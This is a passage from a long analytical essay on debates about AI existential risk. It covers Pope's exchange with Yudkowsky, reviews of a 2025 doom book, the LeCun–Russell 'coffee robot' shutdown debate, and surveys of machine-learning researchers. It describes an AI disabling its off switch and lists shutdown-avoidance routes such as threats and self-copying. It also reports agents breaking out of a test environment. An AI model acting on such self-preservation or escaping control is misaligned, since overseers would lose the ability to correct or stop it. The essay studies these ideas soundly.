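The same discussion found some common ground. Evolution is a good example of one modest claim, that a system trained with a certain reward won't necessarily adopt the goal of maximising it. Pope accepts this and thinks such a goal almost never results. Predicting text is "something GPTs do", he wrote, and they have no inner desire to do it well. Yudkowsky concludes that developers can't choose what an AI will want, whereas Pope thinks rewards strengthen whatever kind of thinking earned them, a process developers can hope to understand and use.

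A few weeks later, Pope extended the argument to the growth of abilities. Soares, the president of MIRI, had warned of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly outrun the methods that kept it aligned, much as human abilities outran evolution's control. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, pointed out that animals lose everything they have learned when they die, and only slight changes in the mix of genes survive. He attributed the human leap to people starting to pass on what they knew. AI training already accumulates what it learns, so he did not expect a comparable leap.

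### Forty dimensions

Yudkowsky also told Bankless that the space of possible minds is very wide and that humans occupy one tiny corner of it, as alike as cars of the same make and model in slightly different colours. This suggests that an AI, which might be anywhere in that space, would probably be nothing like us.

Pope answered that we can infer little about where training will land from the size of the space of possible minds. Almost every point in the million-dimensional space of black-and-white pictures with a million pixels looks like static, but nobody expects a camera to produce static, because real scenes occupy a very thin part of that space. Pope thinks the minds that people could build in the near future occupy a similarly thin part of theirs, because few learning methods work well and the best ones resemble the brain's, which uses a lot of prediction and a little reinforcement.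 He also cited researchers who trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million adjustable numbers by varying only 40 quantities, and others who joined parts of networks from separate training runs. Language models also learn mostly from human writing, which should make them more like human minds.

The figure of 40 is less striking than it sounds. One reader found that the researchers had put effort into choosing which 40 directions to vary, so a random 40 might not have worked. Another reader accepted Pope's picture but denied that it contradicted Yudkowsky's, because if buildable minds vary in 40 ways and humans are all alike in 37 of them, humans still differ little from one another compared with the range of minds that could be built.

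Some arithmetic supports both of them. Suppose human minds cover half the available range in each of 40 dimensions. Together they would fill only one part in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillionth, of the space, yet an AI would never be far outside the human range in any single dimension. Pope is right that volume is a poor guide to similarity, but a small number of dimensions is not evidence of similarity either. His best evidence was the training data. He replied to his critic that developers had already come surprisingly close to human behaviour by training on human text, without copying the brain's design.

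### "This is kinda long"

The post drew 230 comments on LessWrong. In one, Yudkowsky wrote, "This is kinda long," and asked which part he should look at, if he had time for only one, to judge whether the post could survive a reply: "what would be the strongest foot you could put forward?" He also shared another commenter's confusion about why Pope had answered an obviously simplified, off-the-cuff podcast when more detailed arguments existed elsewhere.

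One reader called this response "enraging" because Yudkowsky's supporters often complained that nobody engaged with their ideas, and Pope had done so. Another thought that people who tell critics to read many long articles first should not dismiss a much shorter reply. Others defended Yudkowsky, noting that he had already debated critics extensively, including in long written dialogues with Richard Ngo in 2021, and arguing that asking for the best point was better than ignoring the post.

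Pope answered that he was surest of the section on self-improvement, writing "pretty sure you're just wrong", but was most interested in a reply on evolution. He warned that the evolution section was much longer and left the choice to Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky chose the shorter one. He had said in the interview that people get smarter over their lifetimes, but current AI does not get smarter as you run it. Pope had objected that models do get smarter as developers train them. Yudkowsky wrote that Pope had "straightforwardly completely misunderstood" him. He had meant that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, does not get smarter each time someone uses the finished product. The comment apparently ended, "And that's that, I guess."

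Pope admitted that this meaning had never occurred to him. He thought a person's lifelong learning and a single run of a finished model were completely different things, and did not expect anyone to compare them. He had read a million words of Yudkowsky's writing, including all of the Sequences and several later pieces, but still misunderstood one spoken sentence. He noticed only after the correction that a passage in one of those pieces fitted what Yudkowsky had meant.

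Pope thanked Yudkowsky for clarifying his perspective, added the correction to the post, and argued against the corrected claim. Developers usually separate trying from learning, but this is mostly a choice. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, learned only from finished games, but DeepMind could have programmed it to learn after every move. Researchers do build systems that learn continuously, and these have not been massively more efficient. Pope concluded that adding the ability would not set off the sudden progress Yudkowsky seemed to expect. Yudkowsky does not appear to have answered this revised argument or the section on evolution.

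### Judging a critique by one section

Asking for a sample is a sensible way to triage criticism. Pope's post takes more than half an hour to read, and a full reply might have taken days. Letting the critic choose the section also stops a hostile reader from choosing the weakest. The test gave a clear result, since both men agreed that Pope had misread the sentence. Pope had argued in the post that such clear results are rare in alignment. In computer security anyone can see whether an attack has worked, but alignment researchers usually disagree about whether a new argument has broken anything.

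Critics tend to be surest about narrow points. Pope could be confident about whether models improve in training because that question is easy. The sample never addressed the evolution analogy, which mattered far more to Yudkowsky's pessimism.

One failed section is also stronger evidence about the critic than about the remaining sections. Suppose half of all long critiques are careful, with each objection 80 per cent likely to be right, and the other half are careless, with each objection 20 per cent likely to be right. If a reader checks one objection and it fails, the critique is now 80 per cent likely to be careless. But if it contains nine other independent objections, there is still about an 89 per cent chance that at least one of them is right. A failure in the critic's best section should count for somewhat more than this, if critics can tell which section is their best. The failed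 check is therefore much more useful to a reader deciding whether to trust the critic than to one looking for mistakes in their own view.

It would be better to ask for the objection that, if right, would most change the reader's mind. Pope in effect offered both kinds, and his second suggestion was probably the more useful sample. Someone else opened a prediction market where people bet on how Yudkowsky would judge the post, so that he could use the odds to decide whether to read it.

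### Which version counts

Further down, Yudkowsky repeated his other complaint. Engaging with an unscripted podcast for a lay audience "continues to be a surprising concept to me", he wrote. He said anyone who wanted to grapple with his ideas should pick an item from *A List of Lethalities*, his 2022 list of reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky had asked for the kind of criticism that his own community was least likely to notice. Pope had published such a criticism seven months earlier, in a whole post about item 16, which uses the evolution analogy. In those seven months it had attracted less than 5 per cent as many comments as the new post got in a day. One explanation in the thread was that people enjoy picking apart off-the-cuff remarks.

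It makes sense to answer the most careful version of an argument, because a flaw in a spoken sentence may only be a flaw in phrasing, as the dispute about GPT-4 showed. But far more people heard the podcast than will ever read the list, and listeners would have had trouble finding the list because neither the hosts nor their guest mentioned it. One commenter thought that Pope was really addressing Yudkowsky's audience and that Yudkowsky did not need to reply. A reader with no machine-learning background, who found the EA Forum copy of Pope's post dense enough to need their own summary, thanked him for explaining the other side.

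The arguments a critic must answer depend on the critic's claim. Pope was entitled to tell listeners that the arguments they had heard did not support the conclusion. But he also wrote that Yudkowsky's reasons for extreme pessimism were mostly invalid, and to support that claim he needed to address Yudkowsky's essays too, as he had already done on evolution. Authors also have a duty, because someone who can always point to a better version elsewhere never has to admit a mistake. Yudkowsky did name a text, which was fair, but he didn't know that Pope had already answered part of it.

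### Parables

Two years later, critics had a more obvious text to answer when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They wrote the 272-page book for people who had never read a forum post about AI. They argue that if anyone builds an AI far more capable than humans with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone on Earth.

The book's first part sets out the basic case, the second tells a story about an AI that takes over, and the third is about what to do. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that the book is deliberately blunt because MIRI thinks the public is sick of hedged messages and might respond to a clear one.

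Yudkowsky and Soares relied heavily on parables and analogies, which replace an unfamiliar concept with a familiar one. In the fifth chapter, for example, they argue that an AI with strange goals would not happen to fill the future with flourishing people, any more than we happen to build houses with a prime number of stones. They moved many objections and technical details to a website with extra material for each chapter. Both choices are reasonable ways to shorten the inferential distance, since a reader can follow the house analogy without knowing what a utility function is, and someone with a particular doubt can look it up.

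The book worked for some readers. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* notes that Yudkowsky's thoughts on AI were scattered through the Sequences, and that popular books had not stated his case simply and clearly. The reviewer mostly got such a statement from this book. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it the best long explanation of why everyone would die in *Book Review*. The book also reached people unlikely to read LessWrong. Huntington (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reviewed it for the doctors who read the journal *Family Medicine*, and remarked on its storytelling and fables.

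Others found the parables tiresome or short on detail. Transformer's *Book Review* called the warning important but the book "such a chore to read". *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expressed disappointment that the book did not explain in detail how modern AI works and why current safety efforts would probably fail. Parables help readers who are new to an argument, but they frustrate those who already know it and want to check a particular step.

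### Looking for the missing steps

Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, was one of those readers. She describes herself as a rationalist, part of the community around LessWrong, and takes the danger of superintelligent AI seriously. In *More Was Possible* (2025), she complained that the book left out the most important premise, Yudkowsky's long-held prediction of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes rapidly from below human ability to far above it. The story in the middle of the book depends on a fast takeoff, and she thought the conclusion did too. Yet the book mentions the idea in two sentences of the introduction and never defends it.

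Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, but Collier did not accept this. His reply is understandable, because even if AI improves smoothly, some system will be the first that is able to defeat humanity, and nobody will have tested a safety method on a system that powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one shot at the real test. But if progress is gradual, the last harmless system will closely resemble the first dangerous one, and most of what people learned from the former should carry over. Smooth progress therefore weakens the argument without refuting it. How much depends on how different those two systems would be, which has to be settled with evidence rather than a parable.

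Collier's other main complaint was about how the book uses modern AI. The second chapter stresses that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and treats this as a reason to expect alien values that nobody can control. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AI by hand. Collier suspected that the thesis was "selectively permeable to evidence". She noted that the chapter on why an AI would kill us answers five objections, all of which people had already raised by 2008. She advised newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts, which were long and off-putting but at least contained "the real argument". Yudkowsky had likewise referred a critic of his popular account to his detailed writing in 2023.

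*Contra Collier on IABIED*, whose title abbreviates the book's, calls her review disappointing but agrees with her that details matter. It welcomes the debates other critics had started on topics from scaling laws to the speed of neurons. It prefers the reviews by Alexander and Peter Wildeford, who challenged particular points without losing track of the big picture.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, were much more distant critics. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, and they opened by saying that their critics expect it to destroy the world. They wanted to answer those critics but found no standard argument or single text that represented their view, so they chose the book as the nearest thing. They expected it to offer evidence but found mostly parables. As founders of such a company, they have an obvious interest in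 finding the case weak, but they followed the norm Yudkowsky had recommended to Pope by answering a considered statement instead of an interview. Their objection was that the statement left out the supporting evidence. Ten days later, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), published in the legal magazine *Lawfare*, gave a more moderate verdict.

### The online supplement

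Pope's objection to the evolution analogy is a good test of the supplement, because the analogy is central to the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It*. The supplement's page *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* compares gradient descent with natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares say the two have much in common, because both blindly adjust a system's parameters until it behaves as required. But they also discuss how the two differ, and suggest that the comparison might explain why current AI still seems shallower than people.

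The same page has an answer to Pope's point about human data. An AI does not have to become drunk to predict what drunk people will say, and it doesn't have to become friendly to imitate friendliness. This argument is easy to follow, and it shows that an AI can talk like us without wanting what we want. But it does not show that an AI trained on friendly behaviour will lack friendliness, and Pope's case rested on what training tends to produce.

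Critics continued to object to the analogy between evolution and gradient descent. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* argues, in response to the book's fourth chapter, that training a model for a task is less like natural selection in the wild than like selective breeding. Breeders who want gentle dogs can watch how each dog behaves and choose accordingly, and they have been fairly successful. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist argues that evolution is the only example anyone has of an outer optimisation process that produced a general intelligence, and does not think its differences from gradient descent affect the lesson. The two sides agree about most of the differences but disagree about which ones matter, so listing more of them doesn't help settle the dispute.

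Mowshowitz, who sided with the authors, conceded in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that although the book's underlying arguments answered one critical response well, they were not always easy to pick up from the text. The book was short and non-technical, and people remember the examples. The online supplement helps only readers who suspect the book left something out. A reviewer who thinks the argument lacks a step has little reason to look for it on a website, and may reasonably feel that the book should have included any premise its prediction of everyone's death depends on.

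Sending people to older answers can also make them less willing to listen. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader argued that even an AI with an IQ of 200 would not run the world, since the cleverest humans don't. One person replied that people had rehashed this objection many times. Another gave the traditional answer, that persuasion is itself a form of intelligence, and linked to an 18-year-old essay by Yudkowsky. A third complained that MIRI's supporters answer every point with "Actually we already had this argument and you lost". This commenter accepted that persuasion is a form of intelligence but raised a new question, easily mistaken for the old one, about how an AI would become so good at it when it could practise only as fast as it could try to manipulate real people.

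The argument over the Mechanize essay also spread to the EA Forum, where someone had posted a copy. A defender of the book quoted several passages to show that the essay had dismissed the book's arguments for lacking empirical evidence. The other person in the discussion replied that they had neither written the essay nor read the book, and were relying on Yudkowsky's and Soares's podcasts.

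## Machine-learning researchers and the alignment argument

For years, most machine-learning researchers took little notice of alignment researchers, much as alignment researchers often leave outside critics unanswered. In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article in *Scientific American* telling readers not to fear the Terminator. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Intelligence does not produce that drive, they wrote, "any more than horns do".

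When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, Stuart Russell objected in the comments. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, joined in and summarised each side's position as the argument went on. A LessWrong user, delighted to find the debate happening in public, copied it out as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

### The coffee robot

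Russell made his case with a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. In his version, the agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, but it has a button that disables the person. Russell said that the best plan always includes pressing the button, however small the risk of being switched off, and that the agent needs no hatred or survival instinct to do it.

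He gave no numbers, but suppose the trip takes ten steps, and at each step there is a 2 per cent chance that the person switches the robot off. The chance that the coffee arrives is then 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.82. If delivery is worth 1, the robot's expected reward is about 0.82 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. A robot that maximises expected reward will therefore disable the switch whenever the penalty for doing so is less than about 0.18.

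LeCun pointed out that once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself and people can turn it off. This is true in the model, where the switch is worth only 0.10 to the robot halfway through the trip and nothing after delivery. But the robot does best by pressing the button at the start, so the person would already be incapacitated by then. Some goals also have no natural end. Another participant had mentioned an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, which could always make more.

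LeCun's main argument, however, was that nobody clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be stupid enough to give it such an objective without safeguards. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes. He said designers would add terms to the objective to rule out bad behaviour, and would change it if something unforeseen went wrong. If that failed, people could attack the machine physically or build a second one to stop it.

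If the designers take LeCun's advice and subtract 1 point for pressing the button, the robot expects 0 from pressing it and 0.82 from not pressing it, so it leaves the button alone. However, it could still gain the missing 0.18 by avoiding shutdown in some way the designers did not penalise. *The shutdown problem*, a philosophical paper on the same puzzle, lists several ways, including threats, promises, and copying oneself to new servers. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

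Russell wanted to change the kind of objective instead of adding terms to it. He thinks a machine should be uncertain about what people want and should treat their behaviour as evidence. He and several colleagues had already worked out a simple model of this, in which the robot gains by leaving its switch alone. In the coffee example, suppose the person switches the robot off only when the trip would do harm worth −2. If the robot's objective is to serve the person's interests, its expected value is about 0.45 if it disables the switch and 0.82 if it doesn't, so it does better by letting the person switch it off. This works only if the person is fairly rational. If they press the switch at random, the robot again has a reason to stop them.

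### What counts as a drive

LeCun understood the argument he was rejecting well enough to restate it, as the claim that a robot can't fetch coffee if it is dead and will therefore develop self-preservation as a subgoal. Russell had earlier told *Vanity Fair* that people had explained this to LeCun "in very simple terms", which LeCun took as calling him stupid. Russell seems to have mistaken a disagreement about how people would build AI for a failure to understand the mathematics.

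Some of the confusion came from the word "drive". LeCun and Zador meant something that evolution or a designer builds in, like hunger. LeCun thought subgoals were much weaker than built-in drives, and asked why orangutans, which are not social animals, don't try to dominate others if domination is such a useful means to other ends. Russell's robot has no drive in this sense. It gives self-preservation exactly as much weight as the coffee justifies, which is 0.18 at the start of the trip. Orangutans have many built-in drives and plan only a little, so they are weak evidence about a machine that pursues one objective thoroughly. But it is uncertain whether real AI systems will be that thorough.

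They also meant different things by an objective. Russell was attacking what he called the standard model of AI, in which designers fix an objective in advance and the machine optimises it. LeCun had in mind an objective that people would keep revising, much as they educate children and amend laws. He expected part of it to be trainable, so that people could correct a machine without rewriting its code. He added that developers trained the AI systems of the time beforehand, and that the systems did not pursue any objective while running.

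*Fetch the coffee*, a post replying to Russell's example, uses "goal" in yet another way, to mean an instruction that the machine understands. Such a machine would know that turning the whole building into a coffee pot doesn't count as fetching coffee. This objection looks stronger now than it did then, since language models are good at working out what people mean. But a system may understand a request perfectly and still not be trying to do what the person wants.

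LeCun said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion, so people do correct bad objectives. Russell replied that this proved his point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Both were right about the history. Their disagreement depended on whether people would always notice a bad objective in time to change it, and Facebook's experience with clicks is weak evidence on that question.

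Bengio described the disagreement as one about risk, suggesting that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing the problem and Russell would not. He also worried that as AI systems and organisations grew more powerful, mistakes would do more harm and people would have less time to react. Near the end, LeCun said he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update them. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building something powerful whose bad objective nobody could change. This was a much narrower question than whether intelligence creates a drive to dominate.

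Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, did not think the debate had changed many minds. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he wrote that the participants should have been debating how likely power-seeking is to be the best strategy, or to result from training, given the real world and the objectives an AI is likely to have. Zador had come close to raising this question. He accepted that killing people was a possible solution to the robot's problem, but compared it to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638. Russell had already accused him of denying that 2 + 2 = 4. Russell was defending a result about a toy world, and Zador doubted that the real world was much like it.

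LeCun's remark that no AI system was really autonomous was reasonable in 2019, but companies have since built agents that work on their own for hours. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident makes it harder to assume that competent developers will always include adequate safeguards, though it does not show that AI agents seek power.

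### Quick objections

The alignment researchers who read the debate were not always generous either. One commenter wrote that people who argued like this were perhaps not clever enough to build anything dangerous. A moderator removed the comment from the Alignment Forum, leaving it visible on LessWrong, and explained that pointing at foundational obstacles can look like low-effort criticism. The moderator wrote that the inferential distance was long, and that it is much easier to give a quick reason for being unconvinced than to get the other person to agree that they have made a mistake. Many alignment research programmes also seem to researchers in other programmes to have foundational obstacles, the moderator added, so this kind of sniping would make the forum useless to everyone.

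The same description fits much of what outsiders post about alignment, including LeCun's question about why anyone would leave out the brakes. Another commenter noticed that LeCun's answers resembled work alignment researchers were already doing on AI that does one limited task, AI that follows norms, AI that accepts correction, ways to contain AI, and ways to use one AI to check another. LeCun saw these as obvious precautions, but alignment researchers had found each much harder than it looked. He could have asked why, and the researchers could have started by agreeing with him about what was needed.

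A working demonstration would probably not have changed LeCun's mind, since he never denied that the robot in the model would press the button. When someone asked for a demonstration in *Is there a demo of "You can't fetch the coffee*, people pointed to existing examples in simple simulated grid worlds. One person who replied had written such code himself and doubted that any demonstration would persuade someone who rejected the thought experiment.

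### Ninety-seven interviews

LeCun's opinions were not unusual in his field. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. Of those interviewed, 76 per cent had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment.

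Gates described two arguments to machine-learning researchers and asked what they thought. The first was that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this was dangerous. The second was Russell's point that such systems would have an incentive to avoid shutdown. The researchers were divided on both. Those who rejected the shutdown argument most often said that designers would not choose an objective that caused the problem, or that humans or other AI systems would be watching. LeCun had made the same objections three years earlier.

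Fifty-five of the 97 people said at some point that the argument about designers' intentions was valid. Based on the percentages, about 57 of the 97 had not heard of alignment before, and 30 of them, roughly half, accepted the argument after a few minutes' explanation. Of the 40 or so who had heard of alignment, about 25, or just over 60 per cent, accepted it. People who had heard of the field were only somewhat more likely to agree.

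Five or six months later Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Fifty-one per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. These are impressive results for a conversation of less than an hour. But Gates had no control group, so we don't know how many researchers would have reported a change anyway. The question also allowed only yes or no, and a person who came away more sceptical could truthfully have answered yes. The researchers were also replying to the person who had interviewed them, which may have affected their answers.

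People who said during the interview that they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect later. This is some evidence that the change was real, although agreeable people might say yes on both occasions. The transcript coding also has weaknesses, because one person did most of it without blinding and Gates sometimes skipped questions when a researcher seemed uninterested or frustrated.

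The researchers gave their opinions before ChatGPT existed, so those opinions are now dated. Three-quarters of the researchers thought humanity would eventually build something like AGI, but only a third of that group expected it within 50 years.

### What researchers liked to read

If machine-learning researchers have not heard the arguments, it matters which version they hear first. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave about 28 conference authors eight introductions to AI safety, some of them recorded talks. Participants rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, agreed with it and found it informative.

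They preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers to philosophical ones. Their favourite was *More Is Different for AI* by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor. They gave low ratings to an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, both popular among effective altruists. In their comments, they asked for evidence, realism and the views of AI researchers, and said they disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on existential risk.

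The study was a small pilot with several weaknesses. Everyone went through the materials in the same order, and Carlsmith's talk came straight after Steinhardt's posts, which probably made it seem more speculative. Readers also knew who had written each piece. One commenter wanted to repeat the study with the names swapped, because people may call an argument insightful when it comes from someone they respect and speculative when it comes from a stranger.

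Gates's own talk about the 97 interviews came second, although Gates was not an AI researcher. It averaged 5.4 for how much people liked the content, and Steinhardt's averaged 5.7. A commenter calculated that a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 29 per cent of the time even if people liked both equally. Gates admitted that participants probably knew who was running the survey, and that they had not yet been paid when they rated the talk, but they seemed quite willing to criticise it.

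Researchers can also like a text without finding its conclusion convincing. Steinhardt's posts make no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mention alignment. One LessWrong reader thought the researchers seemed to like arguments for AI safety that left out the main concerns. If so, they objected to those concerns and not to how they were presented. Another reader expected a typical researcher to enjoy Steinhardt's posts and carry on with their career unaffected, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment was a real field. Asking the researchers how much each piece had changed their minds would have helped to settle this.

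### Knowing the vocabulary

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out whether researchers who doubt that AI poses an existential risk know the arguments that it does. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 answered. Of these, 87 reached the last third of the survey. Most were academics, and about a tenth worked on AI safety.

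Only 21 per cent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. In the abstract, Field writes that 21 per cent had "heard of" the idea, but that figure is too low, because another 16 per cent knew a little about it and some of the 63 per cent knew the name. More respondents, 47 per cent, knew the alignment problem well or fairly well.

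Alignment researchers are partly responsible for this. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how they built their own system for training people, funding them and publishing their work, outside the conferences that machine-learning researchers attend. Many expected AI to advance so fast that academic papers seemed too slow. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, described their reasoning as "We can't be standing around writing." This created research debt for outsiders.

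But someone can know an idea without knowing its name. Although few respondents were familiar with the term "instrumental convergence", 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. And 43 per cent had little or no familiarity with the term "empirical risk minimisation", though most of them had probably done it many times. It means choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training examples.

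Field found that people who knew the safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 per cent thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own, against 41 per cent of the others. Those who knew the term were also less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks. But the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

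Twenty-one per cent of 111 is about 23 people, so a gap of 12 percentage points comes to about three respondents. Safety researchers alone could have caused it. If eight of the 23 worked on safety and only one of those eight saw future AI as a mere tool, while the other 15 held that view at the same 41 per cent rate as everybody else, the total would be about seven of the 23. That is 30 per cent, very close to the figure Field found. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship where Field did the study, so their share of the sample reflects how Field recruited people.

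### Does unfamiliarity cause doubt?

Field suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with its premises. Concern leading to familiarity would explain the data just as well, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. If 30 of 100 researchers are worried, and 12 of them and 9 of the others look up instrumental convergence without changing their minds, then 57 per cent of the people who know the term are worried, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. A survey would therefore show that familiarity correlates with concern.

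Field also found that the most worried respondents knew slightly less than others about machine learning, particularly its harder concepts. If a correlation were enough to blame scepticism on ignorance of alignment, it would also be enough to blame worry on ignorance of machine learning, as some sceptics do.

Field tested this by assigning each respondent one of four texts at random. Three were warnings, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents liked Russell's best. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but Field could not show that any of the texts had made a difference.

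This is only weak evidence that reading has no effect, because the texts took less than five minutes to read and the 87 people were divided among four of them, leaving about 22 readers for each. Some of the respondents' written objections were about substance, though, and learning more alignment vocabulary would not answer at least one of them. That respondent objected that a text extended a trend far into the future, and said the same reasoning applied to computer chips would predict that transistors eventually become smaller than physics allows.

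*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares gave a 13-minute talk, Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people whose answers from before and after were matched, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 per cent to about 70 per cent.

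| How much people had heard before | Number | Estimate went up | Estimate went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 per cent | none |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 per cent | 10 per cent |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Expert level | 10 | none | 20 per cent |

Newcomers were the most likely to become more worried, as we would expect if unfamiliarity causes some doubt. But before the event, people who knew more about the subject were not significantly more worried than those who knew less, whereas in Field's survey they were. There was no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the speaker was one of the two people who ran the survey. Few experts took part, so the 20 per cent whose estimates fell were only two people.

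The newcomers may have changed their minds because they were hearing a good argument for the first time, which should move them more than people who have already taken it into account. But newcomers are also less able to spot a bad argument, or to think of the replies that Kestin left out, so they may have been persuaded by a weak one. The survey results would look the same either way. Studies that pair worried forecasters with sceptics and keep them talking for weeks can better distinguish these explanations.

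Both reading studies are open to a more basic criticism. A commenter on the Gates and Burns post objected that it seemed to assume the safety arguments were correct and only the framing needed work. The commenter thought that knowledgeable researchers were rejecting the arguments for reasons nobody had fully drawn out, and was suspicious that these researchers got so little intellectual credit. In reply, Gates pointed to the talk about the 97 interviews, which covers researchers' reasons, and added that people can disagree because they have different aims. A researcher who cares mainly about their own career might reasonably work on AI even if the risk is high.

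The objection is a fair criticism of the reading study, but less so of the interviews, in which Gates asked people why they disagreed. A later study that found the most persuasive introduction for machine-learning researchers would show how to make them agree, but not whether they should. On LessWrong, one participant proposed introducing ideas gradually, so that they fit a reader's existing views before leading to unwelcome conclusions. Another was alarmed because the technique works equally well for false conclusions. The first replied that they would be happy for sceptics to use it on them, which is a reasonable test of whether a way of presenting an argument is fair.

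### Newer surveys and message tests

It is hard to say how much machine-learning researchers' opinions have changed since 2022. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the 1,321 who answered one question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave a median probability of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 language models to compare them with human experts, and in November 2026 it still had to use the 2023 answers as its benchmark.

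*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) offers more recent evidence, though from only 25 people. They were interviewed in August and September 2025, and most came from universities and leading AI companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Almost all were comfortable talking about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster.

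This is very different from the mood of the 2022 interviews, but the two groups are not comparable. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part. They chose some because they had written about AI that improves itself, and found others through personal contacts, including contacts from an alignment training programme. They also gave participants definitions of the main terms, which partly explains why everyone used them similarly. Even so, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Since academics and company researchers both knew the vocabulary, they must have disagreed for some other reason. Company researchers may know more about what their models can do, or they may have absorbed their employers' optimism.

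People who work on AI risk do not all specialise in alignment either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts in AI risk, of whom 125 (46 per cent) listed AI that pursues its own goals against human values as an area of expertise, compared with 60 per cent for lack of transparency. A researcher can easily spend years on AI risk without much exposure to Russell's robot argument.

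Most recent tests of how to present the arguments have used the general public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. For *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), Engagious ran focus groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August, and participants recorded their reactions as they listened. The most successful story began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face break-in, and only then to catastrophes that people or AI might cause in future.

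This order makes sense for shortening inferential distance, since each step prepares the listener for a stranger one. But focus groups are better for finding a promising message than for measuring its effect, and both projects aimed to win public support. A message can motivate people without giving them an accurate idea of the argument, as telling them about lost jobs would not help them understand why a coffee robot might disable its off switch.

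The wording of the arguments may matter less than critics think. People often complain that words like "wants" and "thinks" mislead the public about AI, and LeCun and Zador's article was partly a complaint about projecting human drives onto machines. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this with 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They took published articles about language models and recommendation systems and wrote two versions of each. For instance, one version described companies using algorithms to make predictions, while the other described "smart engines" that make predictions themselves. Most participants read one version, and all answered questions about AI before and after reading.

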